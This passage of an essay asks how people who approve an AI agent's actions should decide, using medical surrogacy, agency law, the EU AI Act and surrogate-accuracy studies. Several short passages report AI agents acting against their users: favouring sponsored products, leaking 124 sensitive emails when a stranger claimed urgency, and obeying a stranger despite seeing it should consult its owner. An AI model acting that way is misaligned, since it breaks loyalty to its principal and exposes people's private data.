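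Some defend the opposite answer. *Consent for others* discusses "critical interests", which concern how a person wants their whole life to go and which others can respect even after the person has forgotten them. A man who built his life around not eating animals may have a critical interest in not eating them at the end of his life. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires a decision-maker to consider both past and present wishes but does not rank them.

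The case for best interests is stronger when the principal's wishes rest on a mistake. An approver using substituted judgment can correct for facts the principal has missed, but not for facts she hears and rejects. Suppose a widow's agent proposes to send $4,000 to a man she met online and has never seen. Her son, who approves her larger payments, has shown her that the man's photographs belong to someone else, but she doesn't believe it. If the son may add only facts that she would accept, he has to approve the transfer, because she would still choose to send the money. Under best interests, he can take the evidence she rejects into account and refuse.

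If she is competent, she can go to the bank and send the money herself, so his refusal may only delay the transfer. A delay can help a lot against a scam that depends on hurry. But the son's case is strong because the loss would be large and the evidence of fraud is good. Neither is true of Ruth's direct flight, which is at most a $250 mistake that she makes knowingly.

### The challenge from disability rights

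Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concerns equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* interprets it as ruling out the best interests standard for adults. Under the comment, when serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should instead follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

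The argument is mainly about equality. Most adults are free to spend the rent on concert tickets, whether or not it is good for them, but adults with dementia or a learning disability can lose that freedom if someone judges their decision-making to be poor. The committee considers such judgments discriminatory and doubts that they can accurately assess how a mind works. It wants states to replace substitute decision-making with support, such as information in plain language, help with communication, and trusted people whom the person has chosen. It says safeguards against undue influence must still respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

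On this view, Miller's father should get help with the decision before anyone makes it for him. The shopping page could show a reminder: "You sent Emma this doll on Tuesday. Do you want to send another?" If he still says yes, a carer might let him waste $30. The mock confirmation page would be hard to defend, because the committee lists deception among the signs of undue influence by a supporter.

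The committee still held this position in 2025, when it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

One reply is that some people leave too little evidence of their wishes to interpret. A "best interpretation" of Joseph Saikewicz's will about chemotherapy would have been largely a guess. In his case the New Jersey court's complaint about naivety seems fair, because asking whether the treatment would hurt him is more honest than attributing a decision to him.

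Will and preferences can also conflict, as they do for the vegetarian. His daughter can follow his lifelong principles or his current enjoyment of ham, but to choose between them she seems to need some idea of which matters more for him. A defender of the committee could answer that she should look for what he cared about most, much as Phillips and Wendler suggest. That keeps her own values out of the decision, but it may also mean taking away a sandwich he enjoys because of a principle he no longer remembers.

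The widow and her online fiancé are a harder case for the committee. It could treat the scam as undue influence, since the man is deceiving and manipulating her. But somebody has to decide when persuasion has become manipulation, and the widow will say it hasn't. The son's view of how badly this will end for her is likely to affect his decision.

After *Aintree*, the two standards often lead to the same decision, because both start from what the person cares about. They differ when her wishes are clear but following them would harm her. English law allows a decision-maker to override the wishes of someone who cannot decide, which the committee rejects. For everyday purchases, the committee's position seems closer to right, because the right to make mistakes does little harm when the mistakes are small and the person can learn from them. The position is much harder to accept when a single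 approval could lead to someone losing her home.

### Predictions as evidence about her good

If a person's wishes are part of her interests, a prediction of them is useful even to someone who doesn't treat it as her decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, apply this idea to software that predicts what patients want. A prominent objection is that such software relies on impersonal information, such as what similar patients chose. They argue that even if one grants an implausibly strong version of this objection, the software could still make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. Because such decisions are common in intensive care, they think intensive care would be a valuable and relatively uncontroversial place to develop the technology.

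Impersonal information is less of a problem under a best-interests standard because the doctor doesn't use it to attribute a decision to the patient. Inferring that a patient would refuse a treatment because most similar people would refuse it does attribute one. Doctors routinely use more modest evidence, such as the fact that most similar patients found the treatment miserable. This informs the decision without settling it, and a doctor can set it aside if the patient's daughter has better information.

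An approver could use predictions in the same way. If software estimates that Ruth would very probably pay for the direct flight, Daniel can count this as evidence that a connection would be worse for her than he thinks. He would still have to consider her savings, which may not have been part of the prediction.

### What an approver can tell from a request

An approval request tells an approver very little about what would be good for the principal. Under the Mental Capacity Act, decision-makers need to consider only the circumstances they are aware of, but they are also expected to consult people who know more. *Conroy* shows that even a nephew who had known his aunt for fifty years may not have asked enough.

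Daniel is fairly well placed to judge what is good for Ruth, because he knows roughly what she has in the bank and how she is feeling. But he may not know what her savings are for, though he could have found out by asking her last week. If she put the money aside for emergencies, a trip home from hospital may be one, and refusing to approve it to protect her savings would defeat their purpose.

Other approvers know one part of the principal's life well. An executive's assistant may judge very well whether a reply will damage a business relationship, but be poorly placed to decide whether the executive should take another board seat while his marriage is in trouble. A carer who visits daily can tell whether a new armchair would help, but may not know whether the family can afford it. Each has good grounds to refuse some requests for the principal's sake and should ask someone else about the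 rest.

A paid reviewer who has never met the principal can judge only what would harm almost anyone, such as paying the same invoice twice or deleting the only copy of a file. This is similar to the pure-objective test in *Conroy*, which requires severe suffering but no evidence of the patient's wishes. A reviewer who refuses Ruth's flight because $600 seems a lot for someone with little savings is guessing about a stranger's life. But the reviewer can see that she set a limit of $500.

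## Approving by authority or duty instead of preference

Under the authority standard, an approver should allow only what the principal has authorised, even if the principal would have been happy with more. If Ruth's limit is $500, a reviewer can refuse a $600 fare without knowing anything else about her.

An approver can also use their own judgment instead of guessing at the other person's preferences. Members of parliament and safety inspectors do this because their job requires it, whereas Daniel would be applying his own taste if he refused the flight because he never pays for comfort.

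### What the law lets a human agent do

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. American courts often rely on a summary of it called the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Its main sections, collected in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), define agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. If Ruth asked Daniel to approve her AI agent's actions and he said yes, he is probably her legal agent, even though she doesn't pay him.

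A human agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, in line with what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes them to do it. Substituted judgment also concerns the principal's wishes, but it allows a wider range of evidence. Someone predicting Ruth's choice can use anything that helps, including her past bookings, but Daniel's belief about his authority has to start from what she has communicated to him. If all she communicated about price was a $500 limit, he can't reasonably believe that she has agreed to $600, however well he knows her taste.

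Ruth can convey permission without writing it down. DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, notes in *Ratification* that a principal's silence about similar past actions is relevant. If the AI agent went over the limit on three earlier trips and Ruth saw the bills without objecting, Daniel has some reason to read the limit loosely. If she booked those trips herself, he has learned only what she likes to buy.

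Daniel can't approve something Ruth never authorised just because he predicts she would want it, but his predictions can cancel a permission she gave. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the human agent should conclude the principal would no longer assent. Suppose Ruth authorised any Friday flight under $500, and her doctor now says she can't leave until Sunday. Daniel should then refuse a Friday flight, even at $300.

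Two duties matter most for an approver. The duty of loyalty requires a human agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. If Daniel would earn air miles from the more expensive ticket, he should tell Ruth and get her consent before he approves it. The duty of obedience requires him to stay within his authority and follow all lawful instructions, with no stated exception for unwise ones. It also covers instructions from anyone the principal has designated. If Ruth had a human travel agent, the travel agent would have to follow Daniel's decision only because Ruth had put him in charge.

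A human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If Daniel wants his daughter to approve actions on his phone while he is on holiday, he needs Ruth's permission first, and he is responsible to Ruth for whatever his daughter approves.

The law also treats Ruth's sedation differently from the dementia of Miller's father. A principal's loss of capacity ends a human agent's authority only once the agent knows that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. Ruth will wake up, so Daniel keeps whatever authority she gave him. A carer who knows that a man's dementia is permanent loses authority over any decision he can no longer make, unless he signed a document that gives it to the carer regardless. This is why it matters to check for a power of attorney, as HomeCare advises.

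### The flight that Ruth wants but has not authorised

Agency law has a close parallel to Ruth's $500 limit. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery by 10 a.m. A human agent who chooses a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable is probably acting within that authority. If the agent spends $150 without authorisation, they must pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, Daniel could owe Ruth $100 if he approves the direct flight.

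Daniel should still keep to the limit when everyone agrees that Ruth would have paid. She may have set it because she knows that she always finds a reason to pay for comfort. If so, ignoring it because she would pay defeats its purpose. The limit also lets her plan, because she knows how much money can leave her account while she is asleep. She loses that certainty if approvers exceed $500 whenever they feel sure she would agree.

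As under medicine's order, much depends on what Ruth meant by the limit. If it only marks the point where the AI agent must check with Daniel, he has authority to approve $600, but the authority standard doesn't determine whether he should. If she asked him only to check that the agent follows her instructions, he has no authority to raise the limit, and the booking has to wait for her decision.

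An action can also be authorised and still be a bad idea. An approver who checked only that the price was under the limit would approve a $490 ticket with a night on an airport bench, even when the ordinary connecting flight costs $350. Daniel's duty of loyalty gives him a reason to refuse, and so would either of the preceding standards. Checking authority is therefore more useful for deciding what to refuse than what to approve.

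### Gaps in the instructions

No principal can list every act they authorise in advance. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes. They clearly don't need separate permission to turn a half-inch socket counterclockwise, but the instruction doesn't authorise them to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Under the Restatement, implied authority covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the human agent reasonably understands them.

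An approver who relies on implied authority still has to guess at some of what the person wants. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Someone who asks for eggs presumably means eggs at a sensible price. But Riedl and Desai also discuss a bird flu outbreak, after which the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food, and an approver can't settle that from the shopping list.

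A defender of the authority standard can reply that the approver should ask the person they are approving for. Daniel texts Ruth, "Direct flight is $600, OK?" If she says yes, she has authorised it, and he no longer needs to predict anything. This is a good argument whenever Ruth can answer in time. Unlike a correct guess, asking also lets her change her mind about the limit herself.

The reply is weaker if Ruth has to answer questions all day. She would soon wish she had kept the approvals for herself, and if she had asked not to hear about flights again, she would be right to complain. So Daniel should ask when a proposal exceeds a limit Ruth set, and use common sense about anything she left open. For example, he can approve an aisle seat if she never mentioned seats, but he should ask about $600 if she said "no more than $500".

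In the remaining cases, Daniel can't ask Ruth. Suppose she is sedated, the last seat home costs $510, and missing it means a $150 hotel bill. Daniel could argue that she set the limit to save money and didn't intend it to cost her more. That is a sensible reading of her instruction. The argument is weaker if the seat costs $600 and cheaper ones are available, because he would have to rely on her love of direct flights instead of the purpose of her limit. If he can't explain the approval by something Ruth said or asked for, he is using substituted judgment and should admit it.

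### Permission after the fact

Daniel may hope that Ruth will forgive him for going over the limit, but the law also lets her ratify what he did. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes a definition of ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, which gives the act the effect it would have had with actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US appeals court, requires that the person consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events.

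The requirement is strict. DeMott describes an injured man whose lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The man then collected $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court held that this didn't clearly follow, since nothing he signed said that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

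If Ruth flies home on the $600 ticket, she keeps the benefit of Daniel's decision, which can be a sign of consent. But the fare is non-refundable, so she may be using the ticket only to avoid losing the money. According to DeMott, American law doesn't release a human agent from liability when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. Ruth could take the flight and still hold Daniel responsible for the extra $100.

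She generally can't keep the seat and tell the airline she agrees to only $500 of the price. Most legal systems reject partial ratification against the other party to a deal, because it would bind that party to terms it never accepted. DeMott also points out that the power to ratify works like a free option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well while the other side may be turning down other buyers. The Restatement therefore lets the other side withdraw before the principal ratifies, although English law doesn't.

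If Ruth was sedated when Daniel approved the flight, she can ratify his approval under American law once she is awake, because she needs capacity only when she ratifies. English law, as DeMott describes it, also requires her to have had capacity when he acted. DeMott considers this restriction unwarranted for individuals, and it is hard to see whom it would protect here.

None of this gives Daniel permission in advance. If he approves the flight because he expects Ruth to ratify it, he is relying on a prediction of her response, much like the forward-looking standard Broström mentions. She may well ratify it, but until she does, he has spent money she told him not to spend.

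### Who can give an AI agent permission

Agency law applies to Daniel more easily than to the software he supervises. Riedl and Desai think the law can guide the design of AI agents, and that designers have neglected loyalty in particular. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so an approver who sees only the $450 offer cannot tell that anything is wrong.

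Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they argue that an AI agent can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Its behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the developer who built the product around it and the user who wrote the prompt, so it isn't clear whose agent it is. It also has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. They cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

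If they are right, the approver matters more, because Daniel may be the only one involved in the booking who can owe Ruth loyalty in the ordinary legal sense. He should at least ask whether there was a cheaper ticket.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text that the model reads, such as a web page or tool output, has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

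Suppose Ruth's agent uses such a model and reads an email from Daniel that says "Approved, book it." By default, the agent treats his email only as information. If Ruth has told the agent to accept Daniel's decisions about flights, his approval counts, though the agent still needs a way to verify that he sent the email. If Daniel types the same words into her chat window, they arrive as a message from the user. The ranking alone wouldn't distinguish him from Ruth, so a product with separate approvers has to track who sent each message.

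Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, an approval relayed by an AI agent without the power to grant it counts as a report that someone approved, rather than the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain can't add to its authority. Claude should also check important approvals against other information it has, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible. The constitution allows different users to have authority over different areas, so one person might decide on a project's design and another on its budget.

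The rule for subagents is similar. If a booking agent tells a payment agent that "the family has approved $600", the payment agent should find out which family member approved it. Daniel may have approved the flight without having the authority to raise the limit.

Written rules don't guarantee that agents will behave this way. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before following a stranger's request, but followed it anyway.

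### The approver as a trustee

The argument for letting an approver use their own judgment goes back at least to 1774, when Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and that he would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who votes as the constituents instruct.

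Burke argued partly that members of Parliament hear the debate before they vote, while voters would have to give their instructions beforehand and from hundreds of miles away. Daniel has a similar advantage over Ruth, who set the $500 limit before anyone knew which flights would be available. He can see the actual options, and might find that the only cheap flight lands at three in the morning.

But Burke also thought that Parliament should seek the good of the whole nation, even against Bristol's wishes, while Daniel is only deciding about one person's trip with that person's money. He can also text her the new facts, which Burke couldn't do for Bristol's voters. Those voters could remove Burke, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest there when he saw that he would lose. Miller's father has no such check on a carer whose refusals he never notices.

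Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), found something right in both positions. A representative has to act independently, or there is no point in having one. But a representative who keeps acting against people's wishes needs a good explanation of why those wishes don't match their interests. By this standard, Daniel can sometimes refuse what Ruth wants, as long as he could explain the refusal to her in terms of her own life. For example, he could refuse to approve a flight because buying it would make her miss the rent, but not because he would never pay that much himself.

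Pitkin's version of the trustee is close to the best interests standard. It gives an approver little reason to refuse an action on grounds unrelated to the principal. To refuse on those grounds, the approver needs a duty to someone else.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the article doesn't mention anyone's preferences.

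An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to rely on it too much, and ignore, override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who reviews an AI system's rejections, for example, should consider more than whether the employer would agree with them. If the system seems to be rejecting applicants because they are pregnant, the recruiter needs the power to stop it, even if the employer is happy with the results.

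Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do, but not exactly when they should do it. It mainly governs how companies design and supply AI systems. A recruiter judging whether a particular rejection is unfair needs another source, such as discrimination law.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. One reason it gave, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

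Daniel will probably never have this duty, because booking a flight isn't a high-risk use. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* also explains that the Act's duties for those who use AI systems don't cover personal, non-professional activity. Still, the Act shows that an approver's job can be something other than satisfying the person whose system it is, as with the recruiter, who is there partly for the applicants.

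### Standards that come with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more broadly against using preferences as the target for AI systems. Much of their argument also applies to human approvers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people work out their preferences from their values and reasons, often for a particular situation, and may have no settled preference between two very different options. Preferences also change, sometimes because people learn something and sometimes only because they get used to what they can have. An assistant that has to match a person's preferences over many years therefore needs to know which preferences count, and it can't work that out from the preferences alone. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected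 should agree on these standards.

A long-term approver can run into the same problem. If Daniel approved all of Ruth's travel for ten years and refused every direct flight, she might stop wanting direct flights. He could then say he was following her preferences, even though his refusals had produced them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants, and that helps with hard choices without trying to run the person's life.

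The argument has much less force for Ruth's single trip. They accept that in narrow contexts, including travel planning, people can usually say how they weigh cost or time against comfort, and that matching those preferences can then be appropriate. So Daniel can't cite them as a reason to ignore what Ruth wants from a flight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea may be most useful for paid reviewers. They point out that when companies ask people to compare answers to train chatbots, those people usually judge whether an answer is, say, helpful or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. A reviewer at an approval gate can work the same way, checking whether a payment matches the invoice or an email goes to the right person without an opinion on what the principal should buy.

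But an approver's role doesn't always determine what they should approve. There is no agreed list of what a good brother approves, and a good executive assistant presumably writes the replies that the executive would want, which depend on the executive's preferences. Roles seem more useful for deciding how much weight to give someone's preferences than as a substitute for them.

### Harm to others, breaches of the law, and taste

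All of these views allow some refusals that have nothing to do with the principal's wishes or welfare. It is hard to keep such refusals from becoming a general right to object. Here are five things Ruth's agent might propose once she is home, assuming she would approve of each.

| The agent proposes | Daniel's reason to refuse | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her landlord she is still in hospital, to delay the rent | It is a lie that costs the landlord money | Refuse |
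| Posting a neighbour's phone number in an online complaint | It exposes someone who hasn't agreed | Refuse |
| Sending a furious midnight email to an old friend | It will hurt the friend, and she wrote it in anger | Hold it and ask her in the morning |
| Declining a cousin's wedding invitation | The cousin will be sad | Approve |
| Giving $40 to a political party | He can't stand the party | Approve |

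Daniel can refuse the first two because Ruth can't authorise them. Her permission covers her own money and time, but not the landlord's rent or the neighbour's privacy. Agency law has a similar limit, since a human agent doesn't have to follow unlawful instructions. Riedl and Desai write, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that the people affected rarely get notice, so the approver may be the last person who can stop the action.

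Harm to others can't mean every bad effect on them. In the wedding example, the cousin will be disappointed, but has no right to Ruth's company. If Daniel could veto anything that made someone unhappy, he would control most of Ruth's social life. Before vetoing something, he should be able to say who would suffer, how badly, and why Ruth isn't entitled to do that to them.

The donation is a matter of taste or politics, and the $40 is Ruth's. Daniel can test his objection by asking whether he would block the same amount to a party he votes for. If he can't bring himself to approve it, he can tell Ruth to handle it herself, or stop being her approver. The Restatement allows a human agent to give up the role by telling the principal. He shouldn't let the request expire, since the agent may treat his silence as a refusal and Ruth may never find out why.

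The midnight email is less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger. A delay does Ruth very little harm and gives her a chance to reconsider. If she still wants to send the email in the morning, Daniel should probably approve it, because it is an unkind email between two adults.

Daniel's veto on these grounds is also limited to stopping actions. He can block the lie to the landlord, but that doesn't entitle him to send an apology in Ruth's name.

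### What an employer can ask for

At work, the employer often has a better claim to decide than the employee using the agent. When the agent books a business trip on the company card, the company is spending its own money on a trip that is largely its affair. A manager can refuse a $600 nonstop flight because company policy caps fares at $500, even if the employee hates connections. Similarly, an administrator can stop agents from sending customer records to an outside app, whatever individual employees would prefer.

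The employer's interest doesn't extend to everything an employee's agent does. Suppose an employee has connected a work agent to a private calendar, and the agent proposes moving a medical appointment that clashes with a team meeting. The manager may reasonably want everyone at the meeting, but the appointment is the employee's, so the employee should decide whether to move it. The company can decide on other proposals, such as booking a meeting room.

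A company's interest also doesn't override duties to other people. A manager can't approve a misleading email to a customer, even if it would save a sale. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require a company to tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at work.

The company that sells the agent can reasonably tell its reviewers to block stolen cards or illegal purchases. But any commission the company earns on the $600 flight is no reason for them to approve it for Ruth. Under the Restatement, a human agent who would profit from a deal in this way must disclose all the material facts to the principal and get the principal's consent. That consent can cover a type of transaction if it is specific enough and the principal could reasonably expect such transactions. A vague line about "partners" in the terms of service probably isn't enough.

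## How accurately stand-ins predict what someone wants

Daniel can check a fare against Ruth's $500 limit without knowing much about her, but to judge whether she would mind changing planes, he has to predict her preference. An approver who uses substituted judgment has to make such predictions for almost every request. An approver who uses best interests often has to make them too, because a person's wishes are part of what is good for them. Most of the evidence on how well people make these predictions comes from medicine.

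### How researchers measure accuracy

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether the family guessed right, researchers recruit people who can still make their own decisions. They describe a medical situation to each person and ask what treatment that person would want. A relative or friend, acting as the surrogate, separately answers the same question on the person's behalf. The surrogate's accuracy is the share of answers that match.

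The most cited result comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006), which reviewed 16 studies that used this method. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which produced 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient.

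Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a typical scenario. A stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. The question is whether you would want the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that would save or sustain the patient's life. Several studies also tested doctors, who predicted patients' wishes less accurately than the surrogates did.

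Accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of decision. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (Bravo, Arcand and colleagues, 2012) reports from the same review that surrogates were 79% accurate about treatment in the patient's current state of health but only 58% accurate about treatment if the patient had dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia or similar conditions, with about half of the studies falling between 64% and 75%.

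Ruth may have good reasons to choose Daniel as her approver, such as trusting him with her money. But these results give her little reason to think he will predict her wishes better than whoever would have been the approver by default.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

The finding that discussion made no difference is surprising, and some individual studies contradict it. Clayton and colleagues describe a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs by Sulmasy's team, in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the pair had discussed end-of-life care in detail. But people who have such discussions may also be closer to each other or have firmer views, which may explain the difference instead.

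Randomised trials avoid that problem, but their results are mixed. In a trial by Ditto's team, patients filled in an advance directive in front of their surrogate and explained their choices, but the surrogates predicted no better. Bravo and colleagues think one short session was too weak a test. They also describe a trial by Barrio-Cantalejo's team, which assigned 171 patient-surrogate pairs to three groups. In one group, the pairs had two sessions with a trained nurse, who encouraged them to discuss what the patient would want in different medical scenarios. Those surrogates were 84.5% accurate, compared with 50.3% and 58.3% in the other two groups.

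Reviewers disagree about what some of the trials found. Clayton and colleagues report that hearing the patient discuss values improved surrogates' predictions in a 1997 trial by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto. Bravo and colleagues report that the surrogates in that trial did no better than the control group on 27 of 30 decisions.

The nurse-led sessions may have worked so well because the pairs discussed the kind of questions they later had to answer. That would be a weakness in preparing surrogates for any possible illness, but it is encouraging for approvers, because an agent's requests are easier to foresee than illnesses are. Ruth can tell Daniel what she thinks about connections, refundable fares and hotel prices, which will keep coming up. A general talk about what matters to her in life would probably help him less.

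Discussing preferences can also make a surrogate more certain without making them more accurate. In a 2008 study of 2,750 couples that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates were less often unsure if the patient had discussed preferences with someone, but they weren't less often wrong. That could be a problem at an approval gate, because a confident approver probably won't ask the principal, as an unsure one might.

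### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

Raw agreement can make surrogates look much more accurate than they are. In a stroke study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency department patients, none of whom was there for a stroke, and a surrogate each patient had named. The first scenario offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Both people chose the drug in 191 pairs and both refused it in one, so they agreed in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. Only the patient wanted the drug in four pairs, and only the surrogate did in another four.

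But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. A surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the surrogates the patients had chosen.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the answers would match by chance. The surrogates also said yes 195 times and no five times. If someone shuffled their answers and dealt them out to the patients at random, both answers would be yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%. Chance agreement is therefore about 95.12%. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the surrogates closed:

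(96 − 95.12) ÷ (100 − 95.12) = 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was low in all four scenarios. In each one, predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been more accurate than relying on the surrogates.

| The choice | Surrogates' agreement with patients | Agreement if everyone gave the patients' most common answer | Kappa |
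|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a trial with fixed 50:50 assignment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates, because nobody can know the most common answer until the patients have replied. Bryant and colleagues also argue that kappa understates the agreement. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa stays low even if most pairs agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. They suggest looking at another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96 for the first scenario. The two differ so much because chance agreement in that scenario is about 5% under AC1's formula and 95% under kappa's.

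Counting the two kinds of error separately is more useful to an approver. The surrogates accepted the drug for 191 of the 195 patients who wanted it, but refused it for only one of the five who didn't. Five patients are too few to give a reliable rate, but patients who would refuse are the ones who most need a surrogate who knows them.

Approval gates have the same problem if most of what an agent proposes is fine. Suppose Ruth would approve 95 of her agent's next 100 proposals. If Daniel approves everything, he is 95% accurate but stops none of the bad proposals. A more careful approver might stop four of the five bad proposals but wrongly refuse ten good ones, and so be only 89% accurate. Ruth might well prefer the careful approver if one of the bad proposals would empty her savings account, but not if the worst of them would only make her overpay for a sandwich.

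### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether surrogates could predict patients' wishes more accurately than a simple rule that used no personal information. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The researchers based the rule on published research about Americans in general, such as a survey of 1,311 adults in which 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

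They then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It predicted patients' answers correctly in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates did so in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios that fitted the rule were easier. Many concerned the patient's current health, or things most people have heard of, such as comas and resuscitation.

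This is a fairer test than the always-yes surrogate in the stroke study, because the rule came from other people's answers. It still involved some judgment, because many scenarios gave no figure for the chance of recovery. For those, the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was negative and acceptance when it was positive.

Surrogates can know something about the patient and still only tie with the rule. A surrogate may recognise the unusual man who wants every possible treatment even in a coma, while the rule always gets him wrong. To end up tied, surrogates must then lose that advantage by wrongly treating ordinary patients as unusual. If so, an approver should start from what most people would want and depart from it only with specific evidence about the principal. An approver could do so for Ruth because of her long record of paying to avoid connections, but not because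 of a vague feeling that she is "careful with money".

### Partners who think they know

People who have lived together for decades might predict each other's wishes better. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) used survey answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners also took part. The respondents predicted how their partner had answered 14 questions about the end of life. Three were about medical treatments, and the other 11 were about how important the partner considered things like living without pain or choosing where to die.

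Between 35% and 81% of respondents were right, depending on the question. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68% in the 2006 review, because on the general questions a correct answer had to match the partner's exactly on a four-point scale. Someone who said "very important" when the partner had said "important" was wrong. On average, respondents matched 5.1 of the 11 general answers exactly, but got 8.6 on the right side of the scale. They did worst on the question about choosing where to die, which 41.8% answered on the wrong side of the scale.

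Respondents did best at predicting whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery unlikely, with about 81% answering correctly. But nearly 95% of the people in the sample said they would forgo it, so someone who gave that answer for every partner would probably have done better. Only 8.4% of respondents gave a wrong answer, and most of the others who didn't answer correctly said they had no idea.

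The respondents were also overconfident. More than 80% said they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, Meier and colleagues found that those who claimed to know their partner's general wishes very well got 0.66 more of the 11 answers exactly right than those who said they knew little. That is a small difference for someone deciding whether to trust their own guess. The stroke surrogates were similar, rating their certainty at 8.4 out of 10 on average in the scenario where they agreed with 96% of patients and 7.5 in the one where they agreed with 49%.

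Daniel's feeling that he knows what Ruth would say is therefore weak evidence that he does. He would do better to ask what she has said or done that supports his guess.

### How predictable people are

No stand-in could reach 100% accuracy if people sometimes change their own answers, so 68% is better than it sounds. If Ruth picks the direct flight on Monday and the connecting one on Thursday, an approver who always predicts the same choice will be wrong once, however well he knows her.

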